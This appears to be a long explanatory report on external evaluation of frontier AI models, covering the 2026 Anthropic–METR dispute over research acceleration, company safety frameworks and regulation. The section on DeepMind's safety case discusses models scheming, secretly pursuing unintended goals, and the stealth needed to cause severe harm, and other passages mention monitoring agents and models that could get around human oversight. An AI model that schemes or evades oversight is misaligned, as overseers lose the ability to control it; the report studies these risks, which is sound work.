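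But a standard method can be consistently wrong about what a model can do. With Princeton's harness, which was the same for every model, a model that could reach 95% scored only 42%. Such an error may be tolerable in a ranking if it affects all models similarly, though the CORE-Bench results show that it doesn't. In a safety decision, the error is a false negative, so evaluators trying to rule out a dangerous capability need to know the highest score that any credible method can produce. They are more likely to find it if several groups use different methods. Charnock and colleagues likewise argue that outsiders' varied methods widen coverage.

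ARC Prize now plans to publish results from both its standardized harness and one that uses the developer's tools, which is a reasonable compromise. It first defended the standardized harness as the fairest way to compare models, as The Decoder reported after OpenAI complained. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standardized harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's features for preserving reasoning and summarizing old material. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the first score measures how models compare under the same minimal conditions, and the second measures how well a model performs with the tools its developer designed for it.

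An external evaluator isn't necessarily independent. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's role in FrontierMath, and it still can't share the commissioned problems without OpenAI's written consent. To be independent, an outside body would need secure funding and control of its own questions. Even then, developers should keep testing their own models, because they often know best how to get strong performance from them.

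### When agreement is weak confirmation

A second evaluation adds little if it would fail for the same reason as the first. Two evaluators that each have a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model will both clear it only 4% of the time if their errors are independent. If they use the same questions, and those questions are the only reason either would miss the danger, both will clear it 20% of the time, so the second evaluator's agreement provides no further reassurance.

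Agreement between evaluators can hide errors in the questions they share. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the FrontierMath problems in June 2026. Ten organizations could have run the earlier version and agreed closely on a model's score while all using the same faulty problems.

Using different AI graders doesn't fully solve the problem, because AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' answers in two large collections of test results. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one collection and 60% in the other, at least about double the rate expected by chance. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, so replacing both graders with more accurate ones could make their remaining errors more alike.

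*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general-purpose language models with models built to make decisions and found a similar pattern. The two kinds of AI judge agreed with each other more than with the human graders. Disagreement among the humans may explain some of this, but the study could not separate the possible causes. Still, an evaluator who checks one AI grader against another may find high agreement and wrongly conclude that the grades are accurate. A better check is to have people grade a random sample, including answers on which the AI graders agree.

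Agreement between evaluators is also more informative when their methods have different weaknesses. If the developer of the invented model finds that it does poorly on written questions, a nonprofit could test the developer's elicitation by repeating those questions with another harness. It would learn more about how dangerous the model is by watching novices use it in a laboratory, because a flaw in the written questions would not affect that result.

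## What did Anthropic and METR disagree about, and how did it end?

In 2026 Anthropic and METR disagreed about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and whether the company's published evidence supported its conclusions. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. The disagreement began with METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report and lasted until November 10, when Anthropic told investors that it had met its capability threshold for automated research.

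Both organisations worry about automated research because a model that can do scientists' work could help produce dangerous technology, including more powerful AI, faster than people can prepare for it.

### The survey of 16 staff

Anthropic's February report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models. Anthropic judged it very unlikely that these models would cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It used AI research, the field it understands best, as an early proxy for all the others. It argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level AI researcher, so the model was not close to automating AI research.

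Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were saturated, meaning that Opus 4.6 scored too close to the maximum for the results to show what it could not do. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that the crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in" replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools and software around it.

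The lowest answer that staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 1% and someone who put it at 45% would have given the same answer. Even if everyone had chosen it, their answers would not have ruled out a large chance that the model could soon do the job.

METR also suspected that the survey's wording would lead some people to understate what the model could do, though it thought mentioning the survey's purpose was reasonable. Anthropic named the survey after ASL-4, the safety level it was considering for the model, and opened it by telling staff that their answers were a main input on "ruling out or in" that level. The table containing the crucial question had a label about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

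Sixteen people is also a small sample. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random and all 16 had chosen the lowest answer, as many as 17% of their colleagues might have chosen a higher one, at 95% confidence.

Five of the 16 at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic messaged only those five directly to clarify what they had meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. Anthropic said the five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It expected such assessments to become "substantially more ambiguous" in future.

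The explanation is plausible, because "drop-in replacement" can mean different things to different people. But following up only with people on one side of a question can distort the result even if everyone answers honestly. Suppose four of the 16 had misread the question, and two of their answers were too worrying and two too reassuring. If Anthropic contacted only the people with worrying answers, it would correct the first two mistakes but not the others. If several people misunderstood the central question, it would have been better to reword it and ask everyone again.

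METR raised a different concern, that staff may feel more pressure to give a low-risk answer in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed these five people hard, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted them among those who thought the model fell short. METR considered that inaccurate. It counted 15 people who had put the chance below 50%, some of them only after the follow-up, and one who had given no direct answer.

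### Why METR accepted the conclusion but not the evidence

METR graded each flaw by how much it mattered to the report's main conclusion. A minor issue is very unlikely to change that conclusion. A significant issue creates meaningful uncertainty about one of the claims, but METR doesn't think it affects the conclusion. A critical issue is severe enough that METR would probably reject the conclusion. METR found no critical issues, but it found several significant ones:

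| Flaw in the February report | METR's grade |
|---|---|
| The lowest answer covered everything from 0% to 50% | Significant |
| Staff may misjudge how much AI can do in their work, as METR's developer trials suggest | Significant |
| AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it | Significant |
| Anthropic gave no explicit argument that AI research is an early proxy for other fields | Significant |
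| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a negative one | Significant |
| The title and wording may have led staff towards low answers | Minor |
| Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk | Minor |
| Only 16 people responded | Minor |
| Anthropic left out the word "modest" when it described the improvements to the model's tools | Minor |

METR treated the size of the sample as a minor issue. A larger sample wouldn't have fixed the problem with the answer options. If 1,600 people had all chosen the lowest answer, Anthropic would still have known only that each of them put the chance below 50%.

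The absence of critical issues is weaker evidence of the report's quality than it seems, because METR had other reasons to believe the conclusion. If METR had relied on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It would have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have graded some of the flaws as critical if the answers had not reassured it.

METR's other reasons came mostly from outside the report. METR's own evaluations indicated that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in the important fields. The model had also been in public use for months without any credible report that it was substantially automating a dangerous science. Anthropic privately gave METR more evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used it. This lowered METR's estimate of the risk, but not enough for METR to call it very low without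 the outside evidence.

Months of uneventful public use are reasonable evidence about what customers can do with a model, but weaker evidence about what an AI company can do with it, since outsiders might not hear about automated research inside the company. They also came too late to support a judgement made in February. METR's agreement in April therefore shows that Anthropic was probably right about the risk, but does not show that it had good grounds for its confidence when it published the report.

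METR's objection about acceleration went beyond the survey. METR was uncertain whether Anthropic could call the risk low merely by showing that full automation was some way off. If AI systems wrote all the code, ran every experiment and analysed the results, while people decided only what to study, AI might advance much faster even though no model had fully replaced the researchers.

It recommended an answer option for chances below 1%, or a question that accepts any percentage. It also wanted more respondents, neutral wording, and details of how long each person had used the model. It suggested that Anthropic report more leading indicators (measures that change before new models appear), such as its research spending and improvements in the efficiency of its algorithms.

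Anthropic received METR's list of objections on March 25 and a draft review on April 14. On April 27, METR sent two finished reviews. The first assessed the report as it stood. The second left out two issues that METR expected Anthropic to correct by disclosing the missing answer and adding the word "modest". METR advises readers to use the first review.

### The factor-of-two threshold

By the summer, the argument had moved from whether a model could replace a researcher to how fast Anthropic's models were improving. The company's commitments on this are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026.

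According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic can meet that version's threshold for automated research in two ways. It can build a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Or it can "observe or expect" AI-assisted progress at double the normal pace, meaning that its models improve as much in one year as they otherwise would in two. The second way covers the kind of acceleration that METR had found missing from the February argument.

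Anthropic measures the doubling against both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the increase. Finally, the trend must seem likely to produce still greater acceleration if it continues.

Including expected progress lets Anthropic act before the evidence is complete. A faster trend appears in test scores only after the company has finished the research and built better models. A developer that waited for a clear trend could already be in the period it had meant to prepare for.

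### The August report in public and in private

Anthropic published its second risk report, a 186-page document describing the situation as of July 15, on August 14. It again rated the risk from automated research as low, though the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that it did so with noticeably less conviction. The company's best task tests were now saturated too.

Anthropic said publicly that AI had significantly sped up its research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that the company did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace of this work. Anthropic also said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code going into its products and systems.

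METR read a private version of the report, in which Anthropic was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate of the acceleration was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using the private figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

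A company working at 1.97 times the normal pace would finish a year only 11 days short of two years' progress, and nobody can measure research progress that precisely. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and it considered the public version an understatement. That criticism is fair, because Anthropic's public wording was consistent with its private estimate but equally consistent with an acceleration of 1.2. Readers could not tell that the company thought it was so close to the threshold.

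Anthropic had some grounds for saying it had not crossed the threshold. It thought its estimate might be too high. It was also fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025, although it believed its models had become "a key factor" in sustaining the faster pace. If AI had contributed little, even a full doubling would not have met the threshold.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its "early warning threshold" by then, though Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not.

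The two organisations agreed much more about the July facts than about how to describe them. They broadly shared the same estimate and view of the risk, and even leaned the same way on the threshold. METR objected mainly that the public statement was more definite than the evidence allowed. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of these reports, but it had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote about the August one in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR reviewed the section as part of a much larger investigation.

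### METR's November assessment

That investigation lasted 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the staffing at about two and a half full-time people, or roughly half a year of work for one person. The investigators held about 15 interviews and examined Anthropic's data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI.

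Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but gave METR more access than it had expected. The data Anthropic shared included scores for models it had never released and the dates when most employees could start using them. METR neither tried those models nor asked to, so its conclusions depend on the accuracy of Anthropic's records.

METR published the results on November 5, alongside its review of the August report. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR said that a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. The conclusion applied only to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade.

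The main evidence METR could publish was a capability index, Anthropic's version of the index Epoch AI compiles from benchmarks. An analyst can plot the scores against time, fit one line to the models before October 2025 and another to those after, and compare the slopes. If the index had risen 10 points a year before that date and 19 points a year afterward, the acceleration would be a factor of 1.9.

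In METR's main analysis, the acceleration was in fact 1.9. Other reasonable choices produced quite different figures:

| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public statement about July | Less than 2 |
| METR's calculation from Anthropic's private figures for July | 1.97 |
| METR's main analysis of the capability index since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
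| The index with models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement for October | About 2 |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Changing that assumption produced most of the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The index alone therefore can't establish that Anthropic's pace had doubled.

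METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Including other developers' models might show that Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic might tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do, in which case the comparison would understate its progress.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier Anthropic system card gave an estimate of about 1.7, and that adding the newest unreleased models raised it to about 1.9. He argues that data from released models alone could still have fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased models made a lasting change in the trend more likely, and an outsider who could test only released models would have missed that evidence.

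The 1.9 also doesn't directly measure Anthropic's threshold, because METR compared the recent pace with an average over 19 months, while Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest extended progress without much help from AI. If the index in the example above had once risen by 12 points a year over a long period without such help, the acceleration would be 19/12, or about 1.6. But if AI had already been responsible for one of the 10 points a year before October 2025, the right comparison would be with nine points, giving 2.1. METR acknowledged that Anthropic's progress had been relatively slow for a stretch before late 2025, which might exaggerate the later increase.

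### How much of the acceleration came from AI?

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this estimate subjective and very uncertain. On the simplest reading, AI supplied 0.8 of the increase from the old pace of 1 to a pace of 2, so without AI, Anthropic would have been progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. An 80% share is enough to meet the policy's condition on causes, which requires only that automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling.

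METR thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part when progress first sped up in late 2025, but that AI had become the main cause by the following October. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not responsible in either period.

Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. One researcher whom METR interviewed said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI had let them try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

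In informal polls on Slack, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the figure were accurate, it would not mean that Anthropic's models were improving 12 times as fast. Suppose a researcher takes two days to prepare an experiment, which then runs for eight days. Preparing it 12 times as fast would cut the total from ten days to a little over eight, making the whole process only about 22% faster.

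In a post on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist proposed that Anthropic's progress might have sped up for a different reason, which was that it had begun to benefit from training models by reinforcement learning to reason at length, as OpenAI had earlier. OpenAI's progress on Epoch's index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained this way. AI agents were too weak at the time to explain that change. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount about a year later.

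This is a serious alternative, and evidence that Anthropic's faster pace has lasted doesn't refute it, because OpenAI's faster pace lasted too. It is partly compatible with METR's view that AI was not the main cause at first, but differs from that view on what was sustaining the pace a year later. METR had internal evidence on that question, including measures of progress at particular stages of research, but the published report omitted much of it.

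According to Bot Mutiny's summary, METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions entirely on its own to the most important parts of training a model. Researchers described early "signs of life" suggesting it might soon.

### What Anthropic removed

METR said it was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. The redacted material included important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and of bottlenecks that might slow research. METR published a table describing in general terms what it could and could not discuss.

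Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company did not immediately comment on the findings. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, later wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

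The reason is credible for some of the material. A precise account of which research methods had improved Anthropic's models, and by how much, would help a competitor, and faster competitors could add to the risk METR was studying. But the redactions also protected Anthropic's commercial position, and readers can't tell which consideration led to any particular redaction. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and said the public had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

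For most readers, the published evidence supports a weaker conclusion than METR's. The index shows that Anthropic's models have probably been improving faster, by a factor that might be well below or above two.

METR disclosed two other facts that affect how far readers can rely on its judgement. One team member discussed a job with Anthropic during the period and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Anthropic had also agreed to let METR check how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but ended the check before METR had reached a conclusion.

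### Anthropic's statement of November 10

While METR was finishing its work, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to describe its risks to investors. Zinner traces how the company revised one passage across three filings. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. On November 2, it admitted that this had already happened and said that it "may imminently meet" the factor-of-two threshold.

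METR published its two reports three days later. The next day, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared them with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company appeared to have already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but was not speaking for it, and had not worked on the assessment or seen the redacted evidence.

On November 10, Anthropic announced in a third filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this conclusion on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed in its current models. It also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

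A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the one in the system card is about what one model can do, while the later one is about the direction of the company's research as a whole. Anthropic's policy also allows the company to meet the threshold by expecting a doubling that it hasn't yet observed.

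Under its policy, Anthropic plans to respond to this situation by recording all critical AI development work and using AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans more ambitious security research, systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended, and better ways of finding weaknesses in its safeguards. On November 10 it said it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold and would report further.

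The announcement only partly settled the disagreement. Anthropic did not say that METR had been right about July or that its own pace had already doubled. It also did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR had seen forecasts for future models but could not publish them. The public can therefore compare the two conclusions but can't examine the forecasts behind Anthropic's.

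### Did METR change Anthropic's mind?

The timing suggests that it might have. Anthropic made its announcement five days after METR published an estimate of about two, and it must have read METR's findings before publication to redact them. It had also been willing to respond to METR in the spring, when METR expected it to correct its account of the staff survey.

But Anthropic had its own reasons to reach the same conclusion. It already had the data it gave METR, and had privately written in its August report that the pace might exceed a factor of two. By November it had newer models and forecasts. A company about to sell shares also has a strong legal reason to disclose a risk it expects to materialise soon. Any of these could have led to the announcement without METR.

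Anthropic warned on November 2 that it might soon meet the threshold, which doesn't settle the matter. The warning came before METR published its reports, so their publication can't have caused it. But METR had finished its fieldwork four days before the warning, and Anthropic may already have known what METR would conclude.

Anthropic's announcement also does not independently confirm METR's estimate, because METR worked from Anthropic's records and an error in them could have misled both. METR estimated how fast Anthropic had been improving its models, whereas Anthropic cited mainly what it expected next. Anthropic's forecast could therefore prove wrong even if METR's estimate is accurate.

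METR's review had a much clearer effect on what the public knows. Without it, readers of the August report would not have known how close Anthropic's private estimate was to the threshold.

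## Who decides when evaluators disagree?

METR could publish its doubts about Anthropic's August report, but only Anthropic could decide whether it had met its own threshold and how to respond. Other developers can likewise accept, dispute or ignore an outside finding. Who makes that choice inside a company depends on its safety framework, the document that sets out its capability thresholds and procedures.

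### Decision rights in three company frameworks

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's experts assess the risks and draft each risk report. Other staff look for weaknesses in the draft, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders to comment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. After deciding, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that elects some of the directors.

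The board and the trust must approve a report only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risks other companies' models already create. An evaluator's disagreement, however serious, doesn't trigger this requirement.

Anthropic must obtain a full external review when a risk report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and redactions would stop readers from judging the report's conclusions. The trust can also ask for a review at other times. Reviewers must explain where they disagree with the report and may publish their criticisms, but the policy does not require Anthropic to reply. Reviewers receive the report at about the same time as the board and have 30 days to comment, so their findings will probably arrive after the executives have decided. Anthropic hopes to have reviews finished before the board sees the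 report.

A capability judgement also has less automatic effect at Anthropic than it once did. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic now says it cannot commit to its strictest recommendations unless other developers follow them too. An outsider who proved that a model had crossed a threshold would now have less power to stop its development.

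Under the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and judges whether a model has crossed a threshold. The chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision about release and accepts any remaining risk. OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms and can act without waiting for its advice. However, the board can reverse the leaders' decisions, a clearer power than Anthropic's policy gives its own board.

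OpenAI works with outside evaluators if it thinks a model needs deeper testing and suitable evaluators are available. The Safety Advisory Group may also ask independent experts to assess the evidence. The group considers their opinions along with its other material, but nobody has to follow or respond to them.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company required one review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before release. These reviews create more opportunities for someone to act on an outside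 finding.

Google DeepMind's 2026 framework includes external evaluations in its risk assessments "as appropriate", according to Charnock and colleagues. Its 2025 framework left approval of a release to a corporate governance body and provided no procedure for reversing that body's decision.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind (2025, except where stated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who advises | Internal experts, other staff and usually some outsiders | Safety Advisory Group | Not clearly specified |
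| Who makes the capability judgement | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Safety Advisory Group, subject to the leadership's final decision | Not clearly specified |
| Who decides on release | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a designated person | A corporate governance body |
| When the company must seek outside evidence | For heavily redacted reports on highly capable models, or when the trust asks | At its discretion | "As appropriate" (2026) |
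| Whether it must answer outside findings | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Who can overrule the decision | Silent, except that the board and trust must approve arguments that rely on comparison with rivals | The board | Silent |

Other companies' frameworks are often vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) compared 12 frameworks with risk management practices in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for governance was 20%. It was often unclear who made the final decision or held a veto, and seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The study graded only written frameworks, so a company with careful but undocumented practices would have scored badly. Anthropic has also rewritten its policy since then.

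### A review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Reviewers can dispute a developer's conclusion without running any tests. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind argued that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developer did not intend.

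*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala et al., 2026) describes how six people examined Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini could not cause severe harm by scheming. They worked on it for about one day a week over three months. DeepMind claimed that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had at least a basic understanding of its own situation and was as good at stealth as the most skilled people. It then used tests to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities. If both claims are true, the conclusion follows.

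The reviewers' most important objection was that severe harm might not require exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, a bad change to a powerful system got past ordinary checks without anyone having to hide it.

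CrowdStrike is the better example of the two. Google DeepMind's paper did not define severe harm, so the reviewers used their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion. Knight Capital lost less than half that. Both incidents were accidents, so they don't show how easily a model could do similar damage on purpose. Still, they count against the safety case's premise that people working under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers found that Google DeepMind had supported this premise with little more than a short analogy.

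Barrett and colleagues also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use by Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The risk would be very different if the model could change Search or Android. The safety case did not specify when it would expire, although Google DeepMind was working to improve some of the abilities it said the model lacked.

Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers otherwise had little contact with the company. They never established whether it had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. Their objections were a reason to reconsider deployment if that decision had relied on the safety case, and otherwise a reason to write a better case. The reviewers praised Google DeepMind for setting out its argument clearly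 enough for outsiders to challenge it.

### Correcting, publishing and testing again

The simplest response to a disagreement is to correct the report, which works when one side has made a factual mistake. METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the staff survey in the spring, and METR made small corrections to its own *Frontier Risk Report* after the companies read a draft. A correction takes little work, but it may improve the wording without changing a decision that rests on weak evidence.

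If the developer and the external evaluator still disagree, they can publish both views, as Anthropic and METR did over the August report. Readers then know that the conclusion is disputed, but they can't judge who is right if the best evidence is secret, and the developer's decision takes effect anyway.

More testing helps when the disagreement is about what a model can do. It let OpenAI settle whether GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, but it would not have resolved the argument about whether severe harm requires stealth.

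Retesting takes time, and the developer has to decide how to treat the model in the meantime. If OpenAI had not tightened its security controls before the extra tests, it would have had more than three weeks of unrestricted work with a model that turned out to be dangerous. A developer that could work without restrictions during testing would also have a reason to keep asking for more tests.

### Acting on the more cautious finding

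A developer could instead agree to add safeguards whenever either its own staff or an outside evaluator thinks a model has crossed a threshold. This would catch more of the dangerous models but also restrict more of the harmless ones.

Suppose that 10 of every 100 models are dangerous. The developer and the outside evaluator each miss 20% of the dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of the harmless ones, and their errors are independent. On average, three possible rules would have these results:

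| When the developer adds safeguards | Dangerous models missed, out of 10 | Harmless models restricted, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| When its own staff flag the model | 2 | 9 |
| When either evaluator flags it | 0.4 | 17.1 |
| Only when both flag it | 3.6 | 0.9 |

A developer that acts on the more cautious finding catches 1.6 more dangerous models and restricts 8.1 more harmless ones than a developer that relies on its own staff. The cautious rule is worthwhile if missing a dangerous model is more than about five times as bad as restricting a harmless one. That is easy to believe when the danger is a biological attack and the restriction is a filter that inconveniences some researchers. It is less obvious for milder harms or more expensive safeguards, such as OpenAI's new monitoring, which Constantin reports has a computing overhead of about 20%.

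The benefit shrinks if both evaluators tend to miss the same problems. The rule also gives a developer a reason to hire lenient external evaluators, since any who raise an alarm will cost it money. The rule would work better if someone other than the developer chose them.

Developers have acted cautiously when they were uncertain themselves. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model was dangerous, and OpenAI treated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for biology for a similar reason. These cases don't show that either company would defer to an outsider who was more worried than its own staff. OpenAI did change Astra in response to SecureBio's finding that an early version rarely refused a particular kind of dangerous request, but there is no sign that OpenAI disputed the finding.

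### Escalation and published responses

An evaluator who thinks that a developer has ignored a serious problem may want to take it to someone with more authority. Charnock and colleagues, in their paper on embedded assessments, consider four arrangements:

- **No formal procedure.** This is the easiest arrangement for a developer to accept, but it gives the evaluator no agreed way to challenge a poor response. METR's pilot at Anthropic in March 2026 appears to have worked like this. Anthropic fixed one bug, which had left some of its AI agents' activity unmonitored, less than 24 hours after METR found it. METR's public report describes no procedure that would have applied if Anthropic had refused.
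- **A senior employee responsible for safety**, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. The evaluator's findings reach a person who must oversee the response. But that person may have reasons to play down bad news, or may lack the authority to make colleagues act on it.
- **The board or another oversight body.** Its members may be able to overrule the executives. This works only if they are independent and everyone knows which problems are serious enough to bring to them. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce comes close, since a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, but it will do so whether or not there is a dispute.
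- **A government body.** Officials may have legal powers to investigate and demand changes when a company's own procedures fail. The evaluator would send them a largely unredacted report. A developer that fears this may refuse to let evaluators in, as long as their presence is voluntary.

Charnock and colleagues recommend using these levels in order. An evaluator would first approach the senior employee, then take serious or unresolved problems to the board. It would contact the government only in exceptional cases, such as an imminent threat to safety. Individual evaluators would also keep their rights as whistleblowers, which matters most when a developer has not agreed to any outside route. Escalation to the government is still a proposal, and Charnock and colleagues expect it to be hard to arrange voluntarily.

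The AI Evaluator Forum letter asks for "prompt and unfiltered communication" with boards. This would prevent an executive from softening a finding before the directors saw it. An evaluator that visits only occasionally also may not learn until its next visit that the company never fixed a problem it found.

Charnock and colleagues also propose that developers publish a response to each report. The developer would list the recommendations it intends to adopt, explain why it rejects any important ones, and later report its progress. It could also name who is responsible for each change and give a date. If Anthropic had followed this practice in the spring, it would have had to tell the public whether it intended to reword its staff survey and, if not, why.

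A developer could still reject good advice for a bad reason, but the reason would be public and the next evaluator could examine it. None of the three frameworks in the table requires such a response, and writing one would take little work compared with running the evaluations.

### What the law and the White House accord require

Some laws and pledges now require developers to obtain an outside evaluation or audit, but a developer can usually meet this requirement while rejecting the evaluator's conclusion.

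The EU's AI Act places legal obligations on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and a developer can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that it is meeting them. Under Appendix 3.5 of the code's safety chapter, signatories must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. A developer is exempt if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early enough and found no qualified evaluators. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

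Signatories must also give the EU's AI Office any available reports from their external evaluators, subject to confidentiality, so the office can learn of a disagreement even if the evaluator never contacts it. The developer still first decides whether the risk is acceptable, but the European Commission, unlike the evaluator, can demand that the developer restrict or withdraw a model.

Section 10 of Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with that section. They must also publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. An auditor could find that a developer had followed every required procedure and still think the developer had misjudged its model. Anthropic's policy provides for a similar review about once a year, which covers "procedural compliance, not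 substantive outcomes".

California's SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, report how far third-party evaluators were involved in assessing its risks. A developer could comply by reporting that it had involved none. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. The threat of fines gives the written commitments some legal force but also gives companies a reason to keep them vague.

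Developers have begun to adapt their documents to these rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company intends to meet the Californian and European requirements. It covers models that OpenAI has released and some internal-only models that could get around human oversight.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is only a pledge. A company could keep its promise to work with independent external auditors or evaluators by hiring one, even if it then released the model over that evaluator's objections.

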